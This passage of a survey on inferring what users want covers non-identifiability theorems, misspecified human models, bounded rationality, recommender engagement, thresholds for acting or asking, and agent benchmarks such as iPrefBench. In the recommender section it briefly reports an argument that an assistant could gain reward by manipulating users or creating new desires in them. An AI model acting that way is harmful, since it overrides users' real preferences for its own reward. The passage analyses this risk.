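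Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, paired with a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's reasoning, good and bad. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R) = π, and has to work out both parts. In their setup, the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation and exactly how the environment works, so it would learn nothing from seeing how the person reacts to a new ramp.

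Their first theorem has two halves:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner *p* such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner *p* and every policy π that *p* can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The first half is true because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. The second half follows from the meaning of "can produce". So if the observer may choose any planner, the walker's behaviour is compatible with liking the long way, hating it, or caring only about the weather.

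This ambiguity can lead to large losses when an assistant acts on its conclusion about what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. A reward function and its exact opposite show why. Suppose the best route is worth 1 and the worst −1, and the assistant picks one worth 0.4. It loses 0.6 compared with the best route. If the person wants the opposite, the chosen route is worth −0.4 and the best is still worth 1, so the assistant loses 1.4. The two losses always add up to 2, which is the worst possible loss, so one of them must be at least 1.

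Most people would reject such strange explanations because they seem needlessly complicated. The second theorem, which Armstrong and Mindermann state informally, says that a preference for simple explanations does not help. For any reasonable account of a person's wants and biases, there are absurd accounts that fit the same behaviour and are simpler. There is also an account of about the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. These are the absurd accounts:

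- The person wants nothing and just follows a fixed rule.
- The person wants to perform exactly the actions they do perform, each for its own sake.
- The person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always does what they want least.

The proof builds these accounts out of any other:

1. Take the shortest program for any account that fits. Running its planner on its reward gives the person's policy, so a program for the policy needs only a few more lines.
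2. A few further lines turn the policy into one of the absurd accounts. For example, give a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy picks and 0 to everything else, and let the planner take the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. Each absurd account is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest account of any kind.
4. For the opposite account, reverse the sign of the reward and add a planner that reverses it back. The behaviour is the same, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the program.

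Armstrong and Mindermann prove all this for programming languages that can express such operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that reasonable accounts are much longer than the absurd ones. A reasonable account has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their own minds. Even if this part of the argument failed, simplicity would still not distinguish a reasonable account from its opposite.

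The observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation alone cannot supply. One example is that people usually get closer to what they want than they would by always choosing the worst option, which rules out the third absurd account. The noisily rational formula is a much stronger assumption. People often agree about what somebody else wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share normative assumptions.

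Looking inside the decision process can help, but it also requires assumptions. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand and calls his bet. Alice may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that Bob will probably lose. Or Alice may want the opposite, to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from Bob's confidence that his hand is better. An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure could see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, but would first have to know which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence.

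The theorems are about an observer who assumes nothing, but every working assistant makes some assumptions. They show that a developer has to choose these assumptions, because no amount of data can determine them. Asking the user still requires assumptions, since an answer is also behaviour. But the assumption that people tell the truth about whether they can use stairs is safer than most assumptions about why they chose a route.

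### What a wrong account of the user costs

Any model of how people behave will be somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) worked out how much this error affects the inferred reward. Their assistant picks the reward parameter θ that makes the observed actions most likely under its model of the user. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from real behaviour, which is zero when every probability is right and grows as the model gives too little probability to what people do.

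One of their theorems gives a discouraging result for continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any set of observed actions and any margin, however small, some possible user differs from the assumed account by less than that margin, yet the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are the ones this user was most likely to take, so unlucky data doesn't explain the error. Because a wheel has infinitely many positions, a user could differ sharply from the account at the few exact positions the assistant saw and match it everywhere else. The overall difference would then be tiny, but the assistant would have learned only from positions where the account was wrong.

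Nobody is likely to deviate in exactly those places, and under a further condition Hong and colleagues proved that errors stay proportionate:

```
expected squared error in θ  ≤  (2/c) × average error in the account of the user
```

The condition is that, as θ varies, the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least *c*. Roughly, if somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never switch them back to vanilla. With *c* = 4 and an average model error of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.01, so θ is typically off by about 0.1. Halving the model error halves the bound. If *c* is tiny, the bound is too loose to be useful, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails. They also assume that only one value of θ fits the data best, so the result does not cover cases like the walker's.

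Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the assumed account of a user affect the inferred reward, using simulated users on small grids and in Lunar Lander. Some users underestimated chance, some cared too little about the future, and some were still learning the game. In each case, small errors in the account led to small errors in the reward. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a model to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they reached a landing pad off to one side, so an assistant that assumed they were near-perfect pilots could mistake the crash site for their target. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation model into the assumed account, the inferred target improved steadily. But they improved the account by adding the right answer to it, so the test does not show that a developer could find a good account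 without already having that answer.

Ignoring a systematic bias is a larger error. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with biases including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When the assistant treated such a person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because they have not looked far enough ahead to see a bigger one. An assistant that assumes noise will conclude that the bigger reward is not worth much more to them.

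Even an inexact account of the person's bias could help. In many cases, an assistant that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount did much better than one that assumed the person's mistakes were random. It also did better when it modelled short-sightedness as a steep discount on later rewards, although the person actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer if the assistant knows about it. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferences, so watching them removed only 0.3% of the assistant's uncertainty. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half the uncertainty. The assistant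 had to know how far ahead the driver planned to benefit from this difference. Every person in these experiments was simulated, because the researchers needed to know the true preferences to score the results.

### Options the user did not have

An assistant can also be wrong about which options the user was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, duller packet that contains more. Suppose a shopper who had seen both would buy the flashy one with a probability of 0.9 if they liked the packaging and 0.1 if they wanted value for money. An assistant that starts with even odds and assumes the shopper saw both would put the odds at 9 to 1 that they liked the packaging. But the shopper saw only one packet and would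 have bought it either way, so the odds should have stayed even. The short way was missing from the walker's options in the same way.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this on grids with patches of lava. The user showed the assistant the best route among those available to them, and the assistant interpreted it using a different set of routes. Regret is how much worse the assistant then performed than it would have done with the correct set, so a negative figure means that the mistake happened to help:

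| Did the user have the best route? | The assistant's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some routes missing, others wrongly added | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Some routes missing, others wrongly added | 2.06 |

The first two figures mirror each other exactly, as Freedman and colleagues proved they must when the user would choose the same route from either set. The last figure comes from a few cases with very high regret. Median regret was zero in every row, but the worst case in the last row reached 24.7. In one such case, the user had only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The assistant's set included that route but not the worse one, and all its other routes were shorter and crossed less lava. The assistant therefore inferred that the user preferred longer routes with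 more lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, because this makes the disasters in the last row less likely. This only partly solves the problem for users with disabilities. If an assistant assumes the walker can take every route on the map, the fourth row applies: the regret is smaller, but the assistant is still wrong about why the walker went the long way. If the user does something the assistant thought impossible, the assistant can easily tell that its set is wrong and should fall back on a safe default.

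### Modelling the limit directly

A developer can model what causes a user's mistakes instead of treating them all as noise. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) represents how much thinking a person does before acting. For example, a person might go to an orange star in a simple maze but settle for a blue one in a maze where the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to find. The noisily rational formula cannot explain the change, because each star has the same value in both mazes. The person may be able to plan only a few steps ahead, which would explain the change, and an assistant could then help by pointing out the first turn.

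Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a planning procedure that gives some answer whenever it stops and better answers the longer it runs, such as a search that looks one step further each round.
2. Work out what a person would do if they stopped after one round, two rounds and so on. A single long run provides all these answers.
3. Find the rewards, and the mix of stopping points for each group of people, that best explain the recorded actions.

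Here is how often it predicted correctly, compared with the best alternative that also fitted a parameter to each group:

| Task | Alternative | Inferred thinking budget |
|---|---|---|
| Next move in a maze, simulated walkers | 20% | 44% |
| Colour a speaker meant, players grouped by skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour a speaker meant, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Next move in chess, players grouped by rating | 43.8% | 44.2% |

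The large gain was in the mazes, where the researchers had generated the data with the same kind of planner that the method assumes. With real people, the method predicted about as well as the alternatives, but its parameter was easier to interpret. In chess, the inferred amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. In the colour game, the weakest players appeared to choose words without considering how a listener might misunderstand them. These are estimates for groups. An assistant would need enough data from one user to make an estimate for that user.

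*More Than Irrational* models a different kind of limit, memory. Its simulated user must look at an object in one room, remember it and then walk to the matching end of a T-shaped maze. At each step, the user may forget each sighting, with a probability that varies from user to user. A user who forgot nothing glanced at the object and left. With a 40% chance of forgetting per step, the user looked for longer, and at 70% they went back to check. A user who immediately forgot everything guessed without looking. Someone unaware of these memory limits might mistake the checking for indecision, or the guessing for lack of interest.

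To estimate the rate of forgetting, the method keeps eleven candidate rates and, for each one, a collection of memories the user might have at that moment. It gives more weight to rates whose simulated users would have acted as the real user did. In one run, 0.4 and 0.6 both remained plausible for a while because they led to similar actions. After 45 steps, the error had fallen by 90% on average. The assistant then learned to leave users alone at rates up to 0.3, give more reminders at moderate rates, and suggest actions directly at 0.9 and above, when users would forget a reminder immediately.

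All the users were simulated and forgot in exactly the way the assistant assumed. The assistant also knew the maze and the user's goal, so it didn't have to distinguish a bad memory from an unusual goal. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can measure a user's limit once it knows the goal.

*Assisted Perception* avoids the same ambiguity by having the assistant ask the user, after each attempt at a task, what they were aiming for. The assistant then looks for a way the user could have perceived the situation that would make their actions sensible. In later attempts it no longer needs to know the goal, because it only tries to give the user an accurate picture of the situation.

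Twelve people tried this on four tasks, and it improved their performance on all of them. In a driving game with a delayed picture, the assistant showed a prediction of the current view. In a navigation task, the researchers had left some objects off the users' map, and the assistant learned to stop mentioning them. In Lunar Lander, it learned that players underestimated the craft's tilt, so it exaggerated the tilt indicator by an amount fitted to each player. This helped players keep the craft more level.

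The researchers could not measure what the participants believed, so more accurate beliefs may not be why they did better. Simulated users did form more accurate beliefs, and their success rate at finding their way around a house rose from 73% to 100%. The method assumes that users keep misperceiving in the same way. Someone who learned to read the true tilt would be misled by an exaggerated one, although the paper reports that adaptation tended to help in practice.

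*Smart Help*, by Cao, Wang and colleagues, deals with physical abilities. A robot assists a simulated person who is making breakfast, making coffee or tidying a room in a virtual home. Six numbers describe the person's abilities: how high they can reach, how much they can lift, and how well they can open things, close things, switch things on and switch things off. The robot can see objects and actions but not the person's abilities or current goal, so it estimates both from the last few moments of behaviour. It learned to do this from recordings labelled with the true values.

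The robot should help only with the step that blocks the person, such as fetching the cup for someone who can do everything else needed to make coffee. Taking over a task that someone can manage may hurt their self-esteem, so Cao and colleagues add a term to the reward for how the person feels about being helped. They report that their system did better than the alternatives they tried. They simulated both the person's abilities and feelings, so the result does not show how disabled people would respond.

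A failed attempt, such as pulling at a fridge door that does not open, is especially good evidence because it shows both the person's goal and the limit they face. But people who know they cannot reach a shelf will often not try, and then their behaviour again looks like lack of interest.

### Clicks and considered preferences

Users of recommender systems are often limited by their self-control. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a platform can fail its users even if it tries to serve them, because it infers what they want from what they do. Their model gives each user two sets of preferences, one that drives impulsive choices and one that reflects considered judgement. People may watch for longer because the content is better or because it is harder to stop, and the platform cannot tell which from the time they spend.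 Whether maximising engagement is good for users therefore depends on whether the content that holds their attention is also content they value.

Suppose someone spends 30 minutes on a documentary they are glad they watched and 90 minutes on short clips they wish they had skipped. A system that counts minutes will rate the clips three times as highly as the documentary. More data of the same kind will reinforce that rating, just as observing more trips before the ramp could not have shown why the walker went the long way.

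*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) extends the argument to other systems that predict behaviour even though their designers care about the state of mind behind it. For example, an algorithm trained on radiologists' diagnoses learns the mistakes they make when tired as well as their best judgement.

A recommender also changes the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that people really like the products. In their formalism, the sales are consistent both with the advertisement overriding what people wanted and with people having wanted the product all along. They also show that this ambiguity can give an assistant an incentive to create new desires. If a new desire is easy to satisfy, the assistant may expect a higher reward from creating it than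 from serving the old one, even if it assigns only a small probability to the new desire being genuine.

To tell impulse from judgement, a platform needs evidence from situations where they lead to different choices. It could look at what people pick today to watch tomorrow, whether they set themselves a time limit, or how they rate an evening's viewing the next day. This again relies on the normative assumption that a choice made in advance is closer to what the person really wants. That is often reasonable, but people also make plans because they want to think well of themselves.

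### Which limits to represent

Each kind of limit resembles a particular preference, and a different sort of evidence can separate the two:

| Limit | What it can look like | Evidence that can separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot perform an action | Dislikes it | A failed attempt, or choices after a ramp, tool or helper makes it possible |
| Did not notice an option | Rejected it | Choices after the assistant mentions it |
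| Plans only a few steps ahead | Prefers the nearer reward | Choices when both rewards are easy to find |
| Forgets | Cannot decide, or likes to double-check | Behaviour after a reminder |
| Believes something false | Wants a worse outcome | Behaviour after a correction, or on tasks with a known goal |
| Acts on impulse | Values whatever they click on | Choices made in advance, or ratings given later |

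A developer can use this checklist to decide which of them to model:

1. Leave out any limit that would not change the help, using the calculation for hidden facts in general.
2. For each limit that remains, write down the preference that would best explain the same behaviour, and what each explanation predicts in the situations the assistant will see.
3. If the predictions are the same everywhere, do not let the model choose between them. Its answer will come from the prior, however much data it has.
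4. If they differ somewhere, make sure the model can recognise that situation. The assistant can sometimes bring it about harmlessly, for example by mentioning the ramp.
5. Learn about limits from tasks with a known goal where possible, so that the model has only one unknown to explain.
6. Get the kind of limit right before refining its size. A rough model of short-sightedness is usually better than a precise model of random error.
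7. List the options the user really had, and allow for some they did not notice or could not use.
8. Keep a record of the assumptions that the data cannot check, so that somebody can revise them when users object.
9. While two explanations remain tied, choose help that suits both, such as a pleasant route without steps, or ask.

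## Choosing whether to act, ask or leave the user alone

An assistant that is 80% sure what the user wants must still choose whether to act, ask or leave the user alone. The best choice depends on both how likely the assistant is to be right and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### Thresholds for acting and asking

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how LookOut, a program that added automatic scheduling to Microsoft Outlook, chose whether to act, ask or leave the user alone. Whenever the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment. It then opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

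Each choice has one value if the user wants an appointment and another if they don't. Horvitz puts these values on a scale from 0 to 1. Here is an invented set:

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Make the appointment | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected values are:

```
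make the appointment   0.2 + 0.8p
ask                    0.8 + 0.1p
do nothing             1.0 − 0.6p
```

Suppose first that the program cannot ask. Acting is then better than doing nothing when *p* is above a threshold that Horvitz calls p*:

```
p*  =  cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of a missed chance)
    =  0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6)  =  0.57
```

Once the program can ask, it should do nothing when *p* is below 0.29, ask between 0.29 and 0.86, and act above 0.86. If the question annoyed the user more, so that both of its values fell by 0.2, the program should never ask, and the single threshold of 0.57 would apply again.

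With these numbers, a program that is 80% sure should ask. But if the user could easily delete an unwanted appointment, making one by mistake might be worth 0.6 instead of 0.2. The upper threshold would then fall to 0.67, and the program should make the appointment without asking. Developers can therefore have the program ask fewer questions by making mistakes easier to undo, without improving the user model.

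LookOut matched its help to how much it could infer. If it could not work out the day and time of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. Even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right place in the calendar. Users could also call up the program by clicking an icon, so it mattered less if LookOut missed a chance to help.

### Whom to ask about the stairs

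In the hotel case, the cheap hotel is worth 10 to a traveller who can climb stairs and −100 to one who can't, while the step-free hotel is worth 7 to either. Booking the right hotel for every traveller is worth 9.7 on average. Suppose being asked a question reduces that value by 0.5. If the assistant asks everyone whether they can climb stairs and they answer truthfully, the average is 9.7 − 0.5 = 9.2.

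Asking everyone may seem wasteful when nine in ten can climb. The assistant could instead ask only the people flagged by the imperfect signal from past bookings and book the cheap hotel for the rest:

```
can climb, not flagged           0.81 × 10          =   8.100
can climb, flagged and asked     0.09 × (10 − 0.5)  =   0.855
cannot climb, flagged and asked  0.08 × (7 − 0.5)   =   0.520
cannot climb, not flagged        0.02 × −100        =  −2.000

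7.475
```

Asking only the travellers the signal flags earns about 7.5, hardly more than the 7.29 from using the signal without asking anyone. The assistant asks far fewer questions, but it asks the wrong people. Flagged travellers would have got the step-free hotel without a question and come to no harm. The largest losses come from the 2% of travellers who cannot climb stairs and whom the signal misses, and the assistant never asks them.

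It would be better to do the reverse, booking the step-free hotel for flagged travellers and asking everyone else, which is worth 9.0. If *p* is the chance that a traveller cannot climb, asking is worth 9.5 − 3*p* and is the best choice when *p* is between about 0.5% and 83%. Flagged travellers have a *p* of 47% and the others 2.4%, both within that range, so the assistant should ask everyone. If asking reduced the value by 2, the range would shrink to between 1.9% and 33%, and the assistant should ask only the travellers without a flag.

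A signal that rarely misses people who cannot climb is a better way to choose whom to ask. The more cautious signal misses one in twenty of them, and asking only the people it flags scores 8.9.

All these figures assume that travellers answer accurately. If one in twenty of those who cannot climb says they can, perhaps from haste or embarrassment, asking everyone earns 8.7.

### When help drives users away

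A fixed penalty of 0.5 per question doesn't account for the cumulative effect of repeated interruptions. LookOut was designed to interrupt politely. It waited longer before interrupting when a message was longer, since the user was probably still reading. If the user ignored its question, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer for an answer when it inferred that the user probably wanted help, or when it detected the user saying "hmm".

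Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model a more lasting cost, which is that people stop listening. They give the example of a car that warns of a collision every time the driver pulls into their own garage. In their model, a user makes a series of decisions, some in familiar situations and some in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always right, but the user follows it only with a probability θ, which stands for their engagement. After each decision, θ changes by an amount that depends on a learning rate η:

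- If the user would have been right without the advice, θ falls to θ(1 − η).
- If the advice prevents a mistake, or the user makes a mistake without it or after ignoring it, θ rises to θ + (1 − θ)η.
- If the assistant says nothing and the user is right, θ stays the same.

When η is 0.3, three needless warnings reduce a fully engaged user's θ from 1 to 0.34, and one useful warning then raises it to only 0.54.

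The assistant cannot observe θ, so it estimates θ from the user's decisions and plans ahead. In one simulated run of 100 decisions, the user was always right in familiar situations and had a 30% chance of being right in unfamiliar ones. The planning assistant gave advice only in the unfamiliar situations, and the user made 91% of decisions correctly, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none.

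The method did slightly less well in Steyvers and Mayer's other simulations with the same settings. The figures there were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, so well-timed advice beat constant advice by only three percentage points. When the simulated user was right only 70% or 80% of the time in familiar situations, the best plan was to advise constantly.

Steyvers and Mayer did not test the model on people. It assumes that users know afterwards whether they would have been right alone, and that every mistake makes them more willing to listen. A real user might blame the assistant for staying silent and switch it off. The model also covers advice rather than questions, though a traveller who has said three times that they can climb stairs would probably react to a fourth question much as they would to unneeded advice.

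Waiting can also let the assistant observe more before it acts. For this reason, *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that take the initiative, treats silence as an action with its own value. Someone who reads an email about a meeting may open the calendar a moment later, which answers LookOut's question without LookOut having to ask.

### Asking about what the user takes for granted

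An assistant can calculate the value of a question only after it has thought of the question. Thinking of it is hard when the user has left something out because it seemed unavoidable. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro and expects to cross the river and pass through the centre. If they were looking forward to seeing those places, they had no reason to say so, since every route they can imagine goes there. The assistant knows about the metro and may recommend it, in which case the tourist would see neither.

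Tulli and colleagues call a place that every possible route passes through a *bottleneck*. Their method looks for bottlenecks on the user's map that the assistant's route might skip:

1. List the maps the user might have in mind.
2. Find the bottlenecks on each one. To test a place, attach a large penalty to visiting it and plan the best route. If the route still goes through it, the place is a bottleneck.
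3. Treat all these bottlenecks as things the user might want.
4. Work out which combinations of them the assistant can achieve on the real map.
5. Ask first about any that it cannot reach at all. If the user wants one of these, no plan will satisfy them and the assistant can stop.
6. Keep asking, choosing questions so as to need as few as possible on average, until one plan can include everything the user may still want.

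Suppose the candidates are a bridge, a square and a riverside path that is closed for repairs. The assistant asks whether the tourist cares about the path. If not, and one route can take in both the bridge and the square, the assistant needs no more questions. Tulli and colleagues argue that starting with the unreachable places is always at least as good as any other order. The assistant can't promise a satisfactory plan until it knows whether the tourist cares about those places, so asking about them later doesn't save any questions.

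They tested the method in simulated grid worlds, without real users. On 4 by 4 grids, it needed an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every candidate. On 8 by 8 grids, it needed 3.2 questions instead of 11.6 in three of the four environments, but the preparation took over five minutes.

The method treats any question as worse than any detour, so it leads the tourist past a square they have no interest in rather than asking whether they want to see it. A developer who knows roughly how much a question and a detour inconvenience the user could compare them, as in the hotel case. The method also finds only wishes that are bottlenecks on one of the listed maps, so it would miss a tourist's hatred of being underground.

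### Inferring and asking on a phone

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current agents correctly choose which details to infer and which to ask about. Researchers at Apple and Ohio State University released the benchmark in October. It has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps. The phone belongs to an invented user, Jordan Avery, and a log of 3,051 past events records what Avery has bought, booked, written and done.

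Every task omits at least one detail, and the researchers labelled each as inferable or ask-only. For example, if Avery says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in the log, but only Avery knows the time and the number of people. An average task has about two inferable details and 0.9 ask-only ones. The agent receives the whole log and can question a simulated user, who answers only what the agent asks. Its instructions are to infer details from the log where it can and to ask about anything important that it can't infer confidently.

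A task counts as completed only if the agent performs every required action and gets every user-dependent choice right. The researchers also measured *recall*, the share of ask-only details that the agent asked about, and *precision*, the share of its requests for information that obtained a new ask-only detail. Repeated questions and questions the agent could have answered from the log lower precision.

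| Agent | Actions completed | Inferable choices right | Ask-only choices right | Recall | Precision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 76% | 51% | 44% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 74% | 42% | 26% | 60% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 69% | 40% | 24% | 77% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 86% | 73% | 39% | 16% | 75% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 78% | 68% | 33% | 26% | 60% | 32% |
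| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80% | 68% | 21% | 11% | 71% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78% | 62% | 29% | 21% | 71% | 26% |

The agents could mostly operate the phone but often made the wrong choices for its owner. Even Opus 5 asked only about one question for every three tasks. Kimi K3 asked about 16% of the details but got 39% of the choices that required asking the user right, so some of its correct choices were probably lucky guesses.

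Inferring preferences may be harder on real phones than in the benchmark, because reviewers edited the log wherever it gave weak or mixed evidence for an inferable detail, until the preference was clear. They also tried to choose ask-only answers that differed from what the app had already filled in. Accepting the app's suggestion therefore fails more often in the benchmark than it would in ordinary life, so real phones may be easier in that respect. The benchmark has only one invented user, so it cannot show whether agents do worse for some people than for others.

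The simulated user seems to have worked well. The researchers checked 89 of its answers and found that 86 were accurate and limited to what the agent had asked. The section on testing covers whether such users behave like real people.

### Four ways to get a detail wrong

Ning and colleagues read through the 175 failed attempts by Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Most of the failures, 89% for Sonnet 5 and 84% for Qwen, included at least one of four errors:

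| | The agent never noticed the choice | The agent noticed it and chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask-only** | *Silent default.* Avery wanted a round trip for a few days, and the agent kept the dates that the app had filled in. | *Silent guess.* Avery wanted a ride with friends. The agent assumed a group of four at most, but there were five. |
| **Inferable** | *Missed inference.* Avery usually picks bar seating at a Japanese pub, but the agent left the seating preference blank. | *Wrong inference.* The agent recorded a run as Avery's usual morning workout, although Avery had switched to cycling. |

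Better thresholds could help with the errors in the right-hand column, where the agent had considered the choice. Qwen's written reasoning often mentioned asking before it settled on a guess. Better thresholds cannot help with the errors in the left-hand column, because the agent never estimated a probability for a choice it hadn't noticed. An agent might avoid those errors by listing every field in the booking form before it starts.

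When the agents did ask, their questions were nearly always specific and answerable, though the agents sometimes didn't list options visible on the screen.

Some tasks deliberately went against Avery's habits. The agents made worse choices when the request contradicted a long-standing preference or when recent events showed that a preference had changed. They asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual when Avery's preferred option was unavailable, which suggests that they respond better to a visible obstacle than to a gap in what they know. Even then, one agent searched ten times for a ribeye steak that the shop no longer had, although Avery would have accepted a strip steak from another shop.

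### Asking before starting

The researchers then gave two agents a separate clarification phase. Before using the phone, each agent had to list the details missing from the request, fill in what it could from the log, and ask about the rest.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | With clarification | Qwen3.8-27B | With clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39% | 54% | 26% | 35% |
| Inferable choices right | 74% | 74% | 62% | 66% |
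| Ask-only choices right | 42% | 82% | 29% | 65% |
| Recall | 26% | 85% | 21% | 69% |
| Precision | 60% | 43% | 71% | 61% |
| Questions per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

Over the whole benchmark, Sonnet 5's requests for information rose from about 50, of which 30 were necessary, to about 230, of which just under 100 were necessary. It asked nearly eight more questions for each additional task it completed. Many people would accept that to avoid a flight on the wrong dates, but perhaps not to get the right seat in a restaurant. In the clarification phase, the agent asks about every detail that it thinks matters and cannot settle, however serious a mistake would be.

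With no history from the log, Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable choices right. With the 50 events most relevant to the request, it got 63%, and the full log brought no further improvement. With more history, it also asked fewer questions that the log could answer, but its recall of ask-only details fell from 34% with no history to 21% with the full log. A record of past dinners for two may make it easier to overlook that tonight's dinner is for three. A developer who improves an assistant's memory should therefore check that it still asks about the current occasion.

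### Other kinds of incomplete request

Four other studies cover cases that iPrefBench leaves out or treats only briefly. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests requests with requirements that users expect but never state, such as keeping files that have no backup when deleting old documents. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) includes requests that are impossible or need the user's approval. *ACCORD* (2026) tests preferences that change or first form during a task. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests whether language models can identify goals that a user has left out because of mistaken beliefs about the situation.

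| Study | Date | Size | Can the model ask? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | February | 205 scenarios | No | 48.3% (GPT-5.2-pro) |
| Chen and colleagues | July | 516 tasks | Yes | 48.6% overall, 61.8% on impossible requests (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| *ACCORD* | August | 200 scenarios | Yes | 29% in shopping, 21% in travel (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Sikes and Sreedharan | November | 500 planning problems | In one of two experiments | 52% in the easiest of five domains (Qwen3.5-27B, without asking) |

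The scores measure different things, so comparing them does not show which benchmarks are harder. For instance, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed.

Their scenarios show that an agent can sometimes find a missing detail by looking around. In one, two colleagues want to share a pair of wireless earphones to listen to a podcast. The phone's sound balance leans heavily to the right, so one of them would hear very little unless the agent checks the audio settings. Acting without looking for this kind of information was a common pattern in the partial failures the researchers analysed. The best model passed 48.5% of the 33 scenarios about accessibility.

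Chen and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty comes from having to involve the user. GPT-5.5 completed 42% of their tasks under normal conditions, 78% when its instructions included everything the user knew, and 13% when the simulated user refused to answer. Some agents asked the right question and got a useful answer, but then forgot an earlier requirement or matched the answer to the wrong question.

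Asking in advance cannot reveal a preference that the user doesn't have yet. *ACCORD* gives the example of someone shopping for running shoes who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates, but wants them as soon as the agent mentions a shoe that has them. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.80 out of 1 on ordinary missing preferences but only 0.23 on preferences of this kind. To elicit these preferences, an agent has to show the user what is available.

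*ACCORD* also prompted the models to consider before each step whether they were unsure of the user's preferences. In the travel tasks, this raised Sonnet 4.5's messages to the user from 4.5 to 7.5 per task, while the share of perfect results went from 21% to 19%. The clarification phase in iPrefBench may have worked better because the answers to its questions already existed. The models in *ACCORD* date from 2025 or earlier, so its scores don't reliably show what agents can do now, but newer models will also have users who don't know what they want until they see it.

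Sikes and Sreedharan found that asking questions can also make a model worse at identifying the user's goals. They gave each model a description of the real situation, the user's mistaken picture of it, and the plan the user expected. Gemma-4-26B identified all the user's goals in 13% of block-stacking problems, and in 42% after asking questions. But Qwen3.5-27B did worse after asking in four of the five domains, falling from 52% to 37% in one of them. The share of answers that included invented goals rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. The language model that played the user sometimes gave false or misleading answers, which may partly explain the worse results. None of the models asked questions without being told to, but the prompt had requested a list of goals and there was nobody to answer, so this is weak evidence of how they would behave with a user present.

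### Sorting the missing details

An assistant can go through the following steps before it commits to anything:

1. List every choice that the action will settle. Include fields that the app has already filled in, and anything the user would expect to happen along the way.
2. Remove the choices that make no difference to the user.
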